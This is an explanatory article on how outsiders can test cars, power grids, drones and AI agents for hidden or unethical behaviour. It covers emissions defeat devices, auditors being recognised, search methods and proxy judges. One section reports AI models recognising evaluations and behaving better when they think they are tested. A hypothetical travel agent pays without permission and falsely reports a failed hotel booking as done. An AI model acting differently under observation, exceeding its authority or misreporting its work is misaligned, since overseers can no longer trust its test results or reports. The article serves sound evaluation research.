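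Passes prove much less. An untried input might still fail, as in any black-box test, and testing also can't show that a system violates the first condition. Say the woman runs the scene with the slower ambulance 100 times and the car always takes 6 seconds. The car may have lost the ability to react in 2 seconds, which would break the contract, but no number of runs can show this, because it might still react in 2 seconds on the next one. The procedure therefore checks only the second condition, and a system could pass every possible test without being robustly clean. Biewer and colleagues note that the two conditions are equivalent if the system always gives the same output for the same input, so this problem doesn't arise for such systems.

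The contract also covers only behavior on inputs close to the standard ones. A car might detect the rollers, for example because the wheels turn while the steering wheel never moves, and then stay clean through every variation a tester drives in the laboratory. A road test like the West Virginia team's would catch this car, so the two methods complement each other.

### A Nissan on the rollers

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns tried their test on a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a Renault diesel engine. The car reduces NOx by feeding some of its exhaust back into the engine through a software-controlled valve. This can reduce performance, and they point out that a manufacturer might therefore be tempted to feed back less exhaust outside a known test cycle. They set κi at 15 km/h and κo at 180 mg/km.

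One of the new cycles had harder acceleration at four points in the 20 minutes, 1.5 instead of 0.94 metres per second squared. The other added a sine wave, 5 sin(0.5*t*) km/h, to the standard speed, so that the car sped up and slowed down slightly about every 13 seconds. On both cycles, the driver stayed within 15 km/h of the standard speed.

| | Standard cycle | Harder acceleration | Sine wave |
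|---|---|---|---|
| NOx, mg/km | 180 | 204 | 584 |
| Difference from standard | – | 24 | 404 |
| CO₂, g/km | 189 | 186 | 182 |
| Verdict | – | Pass | Fail |

The car emitted more than three times as much NOx on the sine-wave cycle as on the standard one, and the difference was over twice what the contract allows.

The first of two good objections to this result is that the standard run didn't match the car's data sheet. The official figure was 60.8 mg/km, about a third of what Biewer and colleagues measured. They thought this was probably because they hadn't calibrated the setup or made the adjustments a manufacturer makes before an official test. If the setup added the same amount to every run, the difference of 404 would still be right. But if it roughly tripled every reading, the true difference would be about 136, which the contract allows.

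The other objection is that constant acceleration may raise NOx for purely physical reasons. The contract measures the distance between inputs by speed alone, so the sine-wave cycle counts as close to the standard one even though the car hardly ever holds a steady speed in it. The run with harder acceleration is some evidence against this explanation, but it had only four extra bursts of acceleration. The CO₂ figures also count against it because they suggest that the sine-wave cycle didn't make the car burn more fuel, but an engine can produce more NOx without using more fuel.

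In *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020), Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, including Mousavi from the King's team, retested the Nissan under stricter conditions. They controlled the temperature, prepared the car as the regulations require and drove each cycle twice. The standard cycle averaged 182 mg/km, against a legal limit of 80. That average was almost the same as before, so poor preparation probably doesn't explain the gap from the data sheet. The car was three years old by then, and wear may explain some of it.

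One of the new cycles helps answer the objection about acceleration, although the paper presents it as a way to test changes in timing. It changes the order of the three bursts of driving within each urban part of the cycle but keeps the planned speeds and accelerations the same. The car emitted 392 mg/km on one run and 316 mg/km on the other. Another cycle was the standard one driven twice in a row, so the second half began with a hot engine.

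| Run | NOx, mg/km | Above the standard 182 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered, first | 392 | 210 | Fail |
| Reordered, second | 316 | 134 | Pass |
| Doubled, first (second half) | 382 | 200 | Fail |
| Doubled, second (second half) | 408 | 226 | Not counted, speed off by up to 25 km/h |
| Sine wave, first | 483 | 301 | Not counted, speed off by up to 18 km/h |
| Sine wave, second | 632 | 450 | Fail |

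Extra acceleration can't explain why the reordered cycle roughly doubled the emissions. But the verdict on that cycle holds under a contract that accepts the standard speeds in any order, and not under a stricter one that accepts only the planned order. Under the stricter contract, the run didn't count because the driver was off by 16 km/h, 1 km/h more than κi.

The standard behaviour also varied. The first halves of the doubled runs were ordinary standard cycles, and they gave 229 and 207 rather than 182. Robust cleanness only requires an output to be close to one of the standard outputs. If 229 counts as one, the reordered run is only 163 above it and passes, as does the doubled run. The sine-wave run still fails by a wide margin, but it is the run most open to the objection about acceleration. Biewer and colleagues caution that the emissions system has internal cleaning phases that start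 unpredictably, which limits how well anyone can compare two runs.

The car clearly emits much more NOx when the cycle changes, since all six altered runs were above 300. These experiments don't establish that software recognised the standard cycle. To show that, a tester would need many more runs of the standard cycle and an input distance that accounts for acceleration.

She would also need to allow for human drivers. A car that accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared gains 5.4 km/h every second, so a driver who is three seconds late is 16 km/h off, which makes the whole run unusable. The 2020 paper therefore introduces a tolerance for time as well as speed. Each moment of one run must have a counterpart in the other within a few seconds and a few km/h, and vice versa. This avoids discarding good runs, but with a generous time tolerance, quite different driving could also pass.

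### Companies that recognise the auditor

Volkswagen's software had to detect a test from the car's behaviour. An online company can detect one more easily because it knows which account sent each request. In 2017 the New York Times reported that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally, and to show them a fake version of the app. A lender could similarly score an auditor's test applicants with a fair model and its real customers with a different one.

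If the lender always recognises the auditor, more queries won't help, because none of them reaches the model that customers get. Theorists have therefore asked what an auditor can learn if the company has a little less freedom. In 2022, Yan and Zhang considered a company that may switch to another model after the audit, as long as the new one gives the same answers to the auditor's queries.

How much this helps depends on what kinds of model the company could be using. If the auditor knows that a lender accepts everyone above some income and refuses everyone below it, she can repeatedly test the middle of the possible range, and ten queries will narrow the cutoff from a range of £100,000 to about £100. To stay consistent with its answers, the lender can then vary its decisions only for people whose incomes fall within that £100. But if the lender could be using any rule at all, the auditor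 can't be certain how it will treat the next applicant, even after seeing its answers about 1,000 others. Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that when a company's models can fit any data, no method of choosing queries is better than picking people at random for estimating, for example, the gap in approval rates between two groups. Large modern models come close to being able to fit any data.

Asking the company for reasons doesn't solve the problem, because it can lie. In 2020, Le Merrer and Trédan compared such a company to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their race and blames their shoes. They proved that a customer can't detect the lie from a single explanation. Two explanations can reveal it if they contradict each other, as when a lender blames one applicant's low income but accepts a similar applicant who earns less, but they found that the chance of spotting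 a contradiction was low in practice.

An auditor can detect manipulation more easily if she has information that the company doesn't know she has, such as private records of which past borrowers repaid their loans. A lender that wants to look fair might approve extra people from the group it usually refuses, including some who obviously can't repay. The auditor can compare the lender's answers with her records and notice that they have become strangely inaccurate. The records have to be private, because a company can prepare its answers for a public dataset. Bourrée and colleagues worked out in 2025 when this kind of knowledge prevents manipulation and how much unfairness a company can still hide.

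Comparing the auditor's results with those of real customers is often simpler. Volunteers could share their real credit decisions, and the auditor could submit the same details under her own name. If the answers differ and the model hasn't changed in between, the lender should explain why. The West Virginia team made a similar comparison between results in the laboratory and on the road. Access to the system's internals helps too, as Goyal and colleagues found with developers who faked their models' answers.

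### AI models that recognise evaluations

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested even though nobody programmed it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The text of the test can contain clues, such as an obviously invented company name or a password that the model finds in plain view just when it would be useful.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify which came from tests. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. These models did better on records of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

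A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is in one, so researchers also count how often models say, unprompted, in their written reasoning or answers that they might be being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in roughly one in eight transcripts from its automated tests for bad behaviour. In early 2026, Apollo Research saw this so often in Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't give a formal assessment of the model. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

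These rates vary a lot with the test, so comparing them across companies makes little sense. They can also be too low, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

Awareness of a test can change how a model behaves. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models not to break rules in secret, and afterwards the models broke them in secret much less often. But the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to normal use. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent awareness of a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. An outside tester can't do this without access to the model's internals.

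The tester can still borrow the idea behind the doping test. The definition of doping requires that the manufacturer intended the behaviour, but robust cleanness only compares inputs and outputs. She can take a well-known safety test as the standard input and change only the details that make it look like a test, such as the invented company name. If the model behaves well in the original and badly in the new version, it has failed, whether or not anyone intended the difference. As with cars, a pass proves little, because she may have left in another clue that it is a test.

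Realistic material removes many of these clues at once. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers described tests built from real user conversations, with identifying details removed. The model writes the next reply, and the researchers check it for problems. Models were much worse at telling these tests from normal use than they were with standard tests. An outsider doesn't have the company's conversations, but she can ask users to donate theirs. This works best for problems that come up in everyday use, and much less well for rare and dangerous situations, which donated conversations are unlikely to contain and which she can't safely create for real.

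A tester needs to hide the test from both the company and the model. If she uses an ordinary account and doesn't announce the test, the company will have trouble giving her special treatment. But the model still receives the same text, so an artificial scenario will look just as artificial to it. A realistic scenario also won't help if the company recognises her account.

The heart patient gets both just by riding in a robotaxi, because nothing marks her trip as a test. She can't make an ambulance appear, but ambulance crews regularly meet these cars, and the ambulances' dashboard cameras could record how long each car takes to move. If the maker's software clears the way in 3 seconds in the simulator but the cars take 20 seconds in similar scenes on the street, she will know that she can't rely on the simulator results, even before anyone finds out why the times differ.

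## Choosing which scenarios to run

The woman can run only a limited number of tests, whether in a simulator or on a closed track. Suppose the maker gives her a day with its simulator, enough for 200 runs, and the car blocks an ambulance without good reason in one of every thousand scenarios. If she picks scenarios at random, she has an 18% chance of seeing at least one failure. On a test track, with time for 20 runs, her chance falls to 2%. She would also learn very little from most of the random scenarios, because almost any car can pull over on a quiet road. *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* describes random sampling as an unguided search that wastes a lot of computing.

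A guided search uses the results so far to choose the next scenario. If the car made way after 4 seconds on an empty road and after 15 seconds with a van beside it, the next scenario might have a van on each side. The failures found this way show which scenarios the car can fail in, but not how often it fails in ordinary traffic.

### Clear violations and dilemmas

The King's test generator looks for both clear violations and conflicts of principle, which need different searches.

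In a clear violation, the car could have met all its duties and didn't. On the scale from the ambulance example, the best available action is worth 0 and the car does something worth −1. The presence of the van or the child doesn't excuse the car, so these are the most useful failures to show the maker. The tester finds them by making sure every scene has an easy way to meet all the duties, then searching for the largest gap between the best available action and what the car does.

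*Using AST to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas* (Reuel, 2022) defines a dilemma as a situation in which every action violates at least one ethical rule, so even the best action is worth less than 0 on the same scale. A tester runs dilemmas mainly to check the stakeholder's rule. The most informative are those in which the model gives two options almost the same value, because if the woman finds the choice obvious, the model has her values wrong.

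Reuel proposes using a simulator to find the most likely paths into a dilemma, so that designers can avoid them. These paths matter to an outside tester too, because the car may have caused its own dilemma. For example, a car that stops half a metre behind a bus leaves itself no room to let an ambulance past. A tester who starts every run with the car already boxed in will never notice this, so she should start some runs half a minute earlier.

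It makes sense to spend the first part of the budget on dilemmas, because if the woman changes her rule later, she may have to throw out some of the violations she found under the old one.

### Falsification

Falsification is an automated search for an input that makes a system violate a stated property. To guide the search, the tester needs a number that shows how close each run came to failing. Pass or fail results alone are not enough, because 200 passing runs would all have the same result.

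She can get one by writing the property in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. In signal temporal logic, which Biewer and colleagues use in their 2023 paper, every trace has a signed margin that is positive if the trace satisfies the property and negative if it violates it.

Say the woman requires that the car always stay at least 1 metre from people on foot, and that within 10 seconds of the ambulance's arrival it open a gap at least 3 metres wide. The margin of a trace comes from a few simple rules:

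- For a single measurement, the margin is the distance from the limit. If the nearest person is 1.6 metres away, it is 0.6.
- For "always", it is the smallest margin at any moment. If the car comes within 1.2 metres of someone at its closest, it is 0.2.
- For "within 10 seconds", it is the largest margin in that time. If the gap reaches 3.5 metres, it is 0.5.
- For two requirements joined by "and", it is the smaller of their margins, here 0.2.

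The car passes, but only by 20 centimetres, and a few more people on the pavement might make it fail. The search then works like this:

1. Run a starting scenario and calculate its margin.
2. Change the scenario a little, for example by moving a pedestrian, and calculate the new margin.
3. If the new margin is lower, continue from the new scenario. If it is higher, usually go back to the old one, but sometimes continue from the new one anyway.
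4. Repeat until the margin falls below zero or the budget runs out.

In the version Biewer and colleagues use, the chance of accepting a higher margin is exp(−β × increase), where β is a number the tester sets. With β at 10, the search accepts a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 about 37% of the time and from 0.2 to 0.5 about 5%.

Without this step, the search could get stuck. For example, the car might be more cautious with three people on the pavement than with one, but fail to find a safe path with six and drive too close to them. To get from one person to six in small steps, the search has to pass through scenarios where the car does better.

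The woman has to be careful when she combines requirements with different units. A margin of 4 seconds isn't comparable to a margin of 0.2 metres, but combining them with "and" takes the smaller number, so the search would concentrate on distance. She can fix this by dividing each margin by an amount she would consider serious, such as 10 seconds or half a metre.

### Adaptive stress testing

A falsification search stops at the first failure it finds, however far-fetched. It might report that the car blocks an ambulance when a cyclist falls over, a bin rolls into the road and the radio cuts out, all in the same second. The maker could reasonably reply that this will never happen.

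Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain that in a setting as unpredictable as traffic, designers can't eliminate every failure, so they need to know which ones are most likely. An overview by the Stanford AI Lab describes the setup. An adversary program controls the car's surroundings and chooses a disturbance at each step, such as noise in a sensor or a pedestrian's next movement. A model of the environment gives the probability *p*(*X*) of each sequence of disturbances *X*. One way to combine the two aims is to minimise

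*c*(*X*) − λ*p*(*X*)

where *c*(*X*) measures how far the run is from failure, like the margin in falsification, and λ sets how much likelihood counts. Suppose a van brakes suddenly in one run out of 50 and a pedestrian steps off the kerb in one out of 100. If these events are independent, both happen in one run out of 5,000. A failure that needs only these two is much more worrying than one that needs ten sensor faults in a row.

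Lee and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. According to the Stanford AI Lab, they couldn't see the simulator's state and controlled the simulator only through the seed of its random number generator. This could suit a secretive carmaker, because an outside tester could search its simulator without learning how the simulator or the car works. The simulator would still have to return some measure of how well each run did.

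*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It found that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which disturbances to choose, discovered more likely failures than the earlier tree search, and did so more efficiently. The paper's plans for further work include a tighter definition of the events to look for. If every contact between car and pedestrian counts as a failure, the adversary may waste the whole search by learning to walk pedestrians into a parked car.

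The tester also needs to estimate which scenarios are likely. The Stanford AI Lab suggests using expert knowledge or real-world data, and an outsider might use traffic counts and ambulance records. If she took the probabilities from a maker who considers emergency scenes rare, the search would avoid the scenes she most wants to test.

A search for likely failures also tends to miss failures that affect only a small minority of pedestrians, such as wheelchair users. The tester can avoid this by putting a wheelchair user in every scenario and counting only the likelihood of everything else.

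### Searching a model of the car

A search may need hundreds of runs, which is reasonable in a simulator but not with a real car. Biewer and colleagues allowed up to 3,000 iterations in their search for driving patterns that would expose a diesel car with doped software. The old European test cycle takes 1,180 seconds, so driving it 3,000 times would take 41 days without a break. Rental companies also usually forbid customers to test rental cars on rollers. The public has no access to models for simulating a car's emissions, and Biewer and colleagues wouldn't trust one from the manufacturer.

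They propose to search a surrogate model instead, a cheap model fitted to the car's recorded behaviour:

1. Drive the car normally and record its inputs and outputs.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the recordings.
3. Run the falsification search on the surrogate, which gives an answer almost instantly.
4. Drive the worst cycle from the search on the real car. If the car fails, the tester has found a real violation. If it passes, she improves the surrogate and searches again.

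Biewer and colleagues carried out the first three steps for an Audi A6 diesel from 2020 and its successor from 2021, and left the drive on the real car for future work. They recorded two trips with the older car and four with the newer one, using a phone app that reads data from the car's diagnosis port. This gave them the speed, acceleration and NOx emissions for every second. Their surrogate predicts the NOx at a given speed and acceleration by averaging the NOx from all recorded moments within 2 km/h and 2 m/s² of those values.

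The property was robust cleanness, and the drive could differ from the standard cycle by up to 15 km/h, as in the Nissan experiment. The allowed difference in emissions was the gap between the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km and the road-test limit, which was 168 mg/km for the older car and 120 mg/km for the newer one.

| NOx, mg/km | 2020 car | 2021 car |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted on the standard cycle | 86 | 9 |
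| Allowed difference | 88 | 40 |
| Predicted on the worst cycle found | 182 | 11 |
| Margin | −8 | 38 |

The search therefore predicts that the 2020 car will fail. For the 2021 car, 100 separate searches found nothing worse than a margin of 38.

To speed up the search, Biewer and colleagues considered only cycles that stay within 15 km/h of the standard cycle. They admit that this can occasionally hide a failure. In a test of fuel use, for example, a car might waste so much fuel that the tank runs dry halfway. The car then can't stay within 15 km/h of the standard cycle, so the search leaves that drive out.

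The predicted failure of the 2020 car is a good reason to drive that cycle on rollers, but it is weak evidence against the car. If the surrogate's figure of 182 is more than about 4% too high, the car passes. Such errors are especially likely in the cycle that the search selects, because the search looks for the highest predictions, and some are high only because they are wrong.

The surrogate also hardly distinguishes gentle acceleration from hard acceleration, because its window of 2 metres per second squared on either side covers most ordinary driving. It would use mostly the same recordings to predict emissions at the standard and the harder acceleration from the Nissan experiment.

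The surrogate also treats every second separately, which is a more serious problem because it can't represent a defeat device that recognises the official cycle from the pattern of the drive. The standard result of 86 is itself a prediction from road trips. If the car cleaned its exhaust properly only during the official test, the recordings would contain only its dirty behaviour, and the surrogate would predict high emissions for the official cycle too. The tester would then miss the gap between test and road emissions that exposed Volkswagen. To avoid this, she should measure the standard cycle on the real car before she searches.

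The general scheme still suits outsiders, since they can collect the recordings through ordinary use. A surrogate for a robotaxi would be much harder to build, because the car reacts to everything around it, not only to its own speed. More powerful models may help. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes earlier work that used neural networks as surrogates to test driver-assistance systems in simulation.

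### Learning what the stakeholder prefers during the search

Falsification needs an exact property, which many stakeholders can't provide. The household with power cuts may recognize an unfair power grid but be unable to give a formula for unfairness. SEED-SET, the method from MIT and Saab, learns the stakeholder's preferences while searching for scenarios.

The main example is a simulated grid with 30 buses, the points where power lines, generators and customers connect. A scenario specifies which of 20 sites get equipment such as solar inverters or batteries, and how much reactive power (which helps to keep the voltage steady) each may supply. That makes 40 numbers, and the choice of sites alone allows more than a million combinations. For each scenario, a simulator calculates four outcomes:

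- *fairness*, how even the voltage is across the grid
- *cost*, the expense of the equipment and the reactive power
- *priority*, how well the plan serves rural and underserved areas
- *resilience*, how well the voltage stays above a safe level

Parashar and colleagues use two Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict the result of each untried case and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. If a tester has tried ambulances at 40 and 50 km/h, the prediction for 45 km/h will be fairly certain and the prediction for 90 km/h will be very uncertain.

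One Gaussian process, the outcome model, predicts the four outcomes from the 40 numbers. The other, the preference model, predicts how much the stakeholder will like the result from those four outcomes. This split makes learning easier because the preference model has only four inputs. It also matches how people judge a grid, by the service they get rather than the equipment's settings.

Nobody can observe a stakeholder's liking for a result directly, so the preference model learns it from pairwise choices. The judge sees the outcomes of two scenarios and picks the better one. If the model gives them scores of *h*₁ and *h*₂, the probability that the judge picks the first is

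Φ((*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (√2 λ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and λ allows for inconsistent answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If the first score is higher by √2 λ, the probability is 84%, and if it is higher by twice that, 98%. The model fits the scores to the recorded choices, so an occasional odd choice has little effect on them.

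The search begins with ten random pairs. After that, an acquisition rule chooses which two scenarios to run next. In shortened form, it looks for scenarios *x* with a high value of

*V*(*x*) = *I*(*g*; *y*) + E[*I*(*h*; *z*)] + E[*h*]

where *g* is the outcome model, *y* the measured outcomes, *h* the preference model and *z* the judge's choice. *I* stands for the information that one thing gives about another, and E for an average over the predicted outcomes.

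- *I*(*g*; *y*) is how much the run would teach the tester about the system. It is high for scenarios unlike any she has tried.
- E[*I*(*h*; *z*)] is how much the judge's choice would teach her about the stakeholder. It is high where the preference model can't tell which outcome the stakeholder would choose.
- E[*h*] is how highly the stakeholder would probably rate the result. It draws the search towards scenarios that match the criterion.

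In the ambulance case, the outcome term might favor a scenario with fog if the woman has never tried one. The preference term might favor a scenario where the car must either delay the ambulance by 20 seconds or scrape a van, because the model can't predict which she minds more. The preference term therefore serves a similar purpose to the search for dilemmas. The simulator runs both scenarios, the judge picks one, both models update, and the rule chooses the next pair.

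### The grid and the drone

For the grid, Parashar and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as the judge. They told it to weight priority most heavily, then cost, and to ignore the other two outcomes. They measured success with their own preference score, which is priority minus half of cost. A plan with a priority of 0.8 and a cost of 0.6 scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A plan with a priority of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1 scores 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, so it ranks higher even though it serves the underserved areas less well.

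Over five runs of each method, SEED-SET reached higher preference scores than random sampling, a single Gaussian process that predicts preferences directly from scenarios, and two methods that look for a boundary between preferred and rejected scenarios. This held on both a small grid with 5 buses and a larger one with 30. The single Gaussian process beat random sampling on the small grid but failed on the large one, and the two boundary methods failed on both. On the small grid, SEED-SET also beat four versions of a method that learns preferences and chooses experiments in separate stages.

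In the fire-rescue test, a drone flies over a simulated neighbourhood and decides, for each building, whether to spray fire retardant or keep looking. Each scenario consists of 30 numbers and sets the positions of things like homes, trees and a petrol station. Most of the numbers don't affect the outcomes, so the search also has to find out which ones do. GPT-4o had to prefer scenarios with a lot of damage from the retardant and a high risk that the fire would spread. SEED-SET again scored highest and covered more of the possible scenarios.

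Parashar and colleagues also tested the acquisition rule with parts removed. The search explored but found few high-scoring scenarios when it used only the two information terms. It did better with only the preference score and best with all three terms.

The paper claims up to 2 times as many "optimal" test cases as the other methods, and 1.25 times better coverage. *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, a web page about the project, defines "optimal" as in the top tenth by preference score. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* reports "more than twice as many", which is stronger than the paper's "up to". Coverage measures how widely the scenarios spread. Neither figure is a count of ethical failures.

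The stakeholder's preferences affect which plan the search finds best. When Parashar and colleagues ran it with one stakeholder who cared mainly about priority and another who cared mainly about cost, the best plan for the first had high priority and high cost, and the best plan for the second had low priority and low cost. An outsider could use this to show a power company how much two groups of customers differ in what they want.

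In another experiment, GPT-4o had to find a fair compromise between a policymaker, a grid operator, a community advocate and a market operator. Both operators initially listed cost as a concern. When Parashar and colleagues removed it from the grid operator's list, the search moved to plans with higher cost and higher priority. The result therefore depends on how many stakeholders list a concern. A company that chose the stakeholders could add a few who care about cost and get a cheaper compromise. It is safer for a tester to run the search separately for each group.

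### What the experiments leave open

In the grid experiment, each scenario is a plan, and the search moves towards plans the stakeholder likes. The household wants to find the plans that leave it without power, so it could tell the judge to pick the worse outcome of each pair, as in the fire-rescue experiment, where a harder scenario counts as "preferred". *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?* describes SEED-SET as finding the scenarios most likely to reveal ethical failures. That description fits the drone better than the grid, where the search in effect looks for good plans.

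The drone was also a very limited system. Parashar and colleagues simulated its flight once and used the same circular path in every scenario, regardless of the buildings. The museum was always outside its view. The experiment can show that the search works, but it reveals little about how a real rescue drone would behave.

The hand-made preference score doesn't quite match what GPT-4o had to do. The prompt told it to choose the cheaper plan whenever two priorities were within 0.5 of each other, and otherwise the plan with the higher priority. Take three invented plans, with priority and cost both on a scale from 0 to 1:

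| | Priority | Cost | Priority minus half of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Plan B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Plan C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A is best and C is worst by the preference score. But a judge who follows the prompt chooses B over A, because their priorities differ by only 0.4 and B is cheaper. It chooses C over B for the same reason. It chooses A over C, however, because their priorities differ by 0.8. These choices form a cycle, so no set of scores can fit all three, although the preference model assumes such scores exist.

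Parashar and colleagues checked their preference score against GPT-4o's choices. They had GPT-4o compare many pairs of results, then used its choices to rank the results with a method designed for rating video-game players. The trends roughly matched, so the mismatch may not have mattered much in these experiments. Still, a tester who writes a rule with a threshold should check it for circles like this one.

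A more important limitation for outsiders is that the tester has to list all the relevant outcomes before the search begins. If the household's real complaint is that the power goes off at night, when someone needs a breathing machine, none of the four outcomes covers it. The judge receives only those four numbers, so it can't detect any other problem. In the King's loop, a stakeholder watches the scene and can notice a child on the pavement whom the tester never thought to include. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete list can make the testing inaccurate.

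### Can a language model stand in for the stakeholder?

GPT-4o acted as a proxy judge, a language model that gives verdicts on a stakeholder's behalf. Parashar told MIT News that people get tired and inconsistent after hundreds or thousands of scenarios. Experts are also expensive, and some are biased.

Parashar and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the proxy. In the fire-rescue case, they tried five settings for the randomness of GPT-4o's answers, three language models, and three prompts, two of which were deliberately vaguer. The average preference score stayed between 5.23 and 5.40, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 each time.

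This is good evidence that the proxies are consistent, but it doesn't show that their judgments match any person's. The judge's original prompt specified exactly which two numbers should be high. Any competent language model can apply that criterion, as can a one-line formula. A stakeholder needs a proxy mainly when her criterion is too vague to state this precisely, and then there is no formula to check the proxy against.

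The paper's only comparison with real people uses an old dataset of how travellers between Sydney and Melbourne chose to make the trip. GPT-4o saw the details of 12 travellers and then had to say which of two new profiles was more likely to fly. Parashar and colleagues compared the average profile it picked with the average of the people who really flew:

| | Real air travellers | GPT-4o's picks |
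|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 125 | 115 |
| Waiting time | 47 | 87 |
| Cost of the journey | 98 | 135 |
| Combined cost, including time | 114 | 153 |
| Household income | 42 | 63 |
| Size of party | 1.57 | 1.53 |

Travel time and party size match closely. Parashar and colleagues also count income as a good match, but the profiles GPT-4o picked have incomes about 50% too high and waiting times 87% too high. Part of this error comes from the simulator, which generated too many profiles with long waits and high incomes, so the table can't show how good a judge GPT-4o is. The table also compares averages, not individual choices. Even a perfect match would show only that GPT-4o can predict who flies, which is a different skill from judging what someone would consider fair.

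No experiment has yet compared the proxy's judgments with those of real stakeholders on the same pairs. According to MIT News, the researchers still have to run a user study to find out whether the scenarios help with real decisions.

A tester can do a small version of this herself. The heart patient could judge 50 pairs before she sees the proxy's answers. If she and the proxy agree on 45, the true rate of agreement is probably between 78% and 97%. She should include plenty of close calls, since agreement on easy pairs means little. She should also judge some pairs from the end of the search, because the search favours scenarios that the proxy rates highly, including any that it rates highly by mistake.

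She may be able to judge the comparisons herself instead of using a proxy. *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?* points out that the tester can replace the language model with a survey of real people and leave the rest of the method unchanged. At 20 seconds each, 100 comparisons would take her about half an hour. If SEED-SET needs as few evaluations as its designers hope, 100 may be enough for one stakeholder.

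## Judging AI agents by their actions and reports

A tester can judge a driverless car by how it moves, but an AI agent acts through tools. A language model reads a request, then searches the web, runs programs, sends messages or spends money until it treats the task as finished, and then reports what it did. Suppose the heart patient asks an agent to book a train and a hotel for her appointment with a specialist in Leeds. A few minutes later, it reports that both are booked. To judge the agent, she also needs to know what it did along the way, whether the bookings exist, and whether it caused trouble for anyone else.

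The company that runs the agent may show users only part of the log of its actions. A tester can get her own record of the agent's searches, messages and payments by having it use tools she controls, such as a mock booking site and an email account. After the run, she can check the site's database, which is better evidence of a booking than the log because the log may show a request that the site rejected. Effects on other people are harder to find. For example, a log can show that the agent reserved a room, but not that the hotel turned another guest away as a result.

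### Gaps in the testing of generated content

Testers lack some basic tools even for systems that only produce text, code or images. Tan, Wang and Li (2026), in *Ethics Testing*, describe four gaps:

- Software engineers, ethicists and social scientists don't share an understanding of what ethics requires of a program.
- Ethics is not among the standard measures of software quality. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 lists eight qualities, such as reliability and security, and all have only a loose connection with ethics.
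- Systematic test strategies exist mainly for fairness, where a tester can swap one group for another. Harmful content can be a threat, a scam, encouragement to self-harm and much else, so no single swap covers it.
- Testers have no ready oracle for output that mixes new content with a written explanation or warning.

Tan and colleagues propose that testers start with an innocent request, change it by a fixed rule so that it invites something unethical, and record whether the system refuses and what it produces. For example, a tester asks a coding assistant to rename part of a program to "genocide". Their five case studies show that this approach can elicit unethical output, but not how often. Judging the output also takes care, because a programmer at a history archive might have a good reason to use that name.

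This method suits a chatbot better than an agent. An agent can spend someone's money without permission while producing only polite text, so the tester would have to count its actions as part of its output. An agent may also do harm after an innocent request, and a method that corrupts the request would miss this.

### When a finished task is still a failure

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, start from the agent's actions. They separate four things that a single success score would combine, and none of them guarantees the next:

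run completion ⇏ task success ⇏ service fulfilment ⇏ stakeholder value

An agent booking a trip can finish its run without getting a ticket. If it gets the ticket but leaves the hotel unpaid, the task has succeeded but the service is incomplete. Even a complete service can leave the user worse off, for example if she spends longer supervising the agent than she would have spent booking the trip herself.

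One of their examples is a travel agent that reaches the right destination through a purchase nobody approved. To see how their verdicts work, suppose the patient sets a limit of £200 and tells the agent to ask before paying for anything. The agent finds a suitable train for £95 and buys a non-refundable ticket without asking. It then requests a room for £80, but the hotel's site times out. It reports that the train and the hotel are booked.

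Wang and colleagues give seven separate verdicts, which might come out like this:

| Verdict | What it covers | The trip to Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| O | Outcome and obligations | Train booked, hotel unknown |
| A | Authority and limits | Fail, because the agent paid without asking |
| C | Commitments to other parties | Unclear whether she owes the hotel £80 |
| R | Continuity and recovery | Fail, because the agent didn't check the room after the time-out |
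| E | Evidence she can check and dispute | Record of the payment, no hotel confirmation |
| H | Human work | 40 minutes on the phone to the hotel |
| V | Value to stakeholders | Negative, because her sister had offered to drive her for nothing |

The sister's offer is the reason the patient wanted to be asked. A test that checked only for a train to Leeds under £200 would have passed the agent. Averaging the seven verdicts could also hide the problem, since a cheap ticket at the right time might make up for the missing permission. Wang and colleagues therefore report the verdicts side by side. They also don't count a service as fulfilled while a required fact is unknown or in dispute, so the uncertainty about the hotel is enough to keep this service from counting as fulfilled.

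They add four rules that a tester can turn into scenarios. The agent must have authority before it takes an action with consequences, so approval after the payment doesn't change a failing verdict. The agent's promise to a hotel doesn't bind the patient until someone has authorised it in the agreed way. If she withdraws her permission, the agent must stop buying things, but its earlier purchases still stand. The agent must not treat the end of a run as proof that it has met its obligations. A tester with only black-box access can delay an approval, withdraw permission halfway, or make the mock site time out to see whether the agent books the room twice.

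These tests also need a user, and Wang and colleagues warn that a simulated user who always cooperates can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If the result depends on the simulated user, they want the tester to check it against real people or repeat the test with a different simulation.

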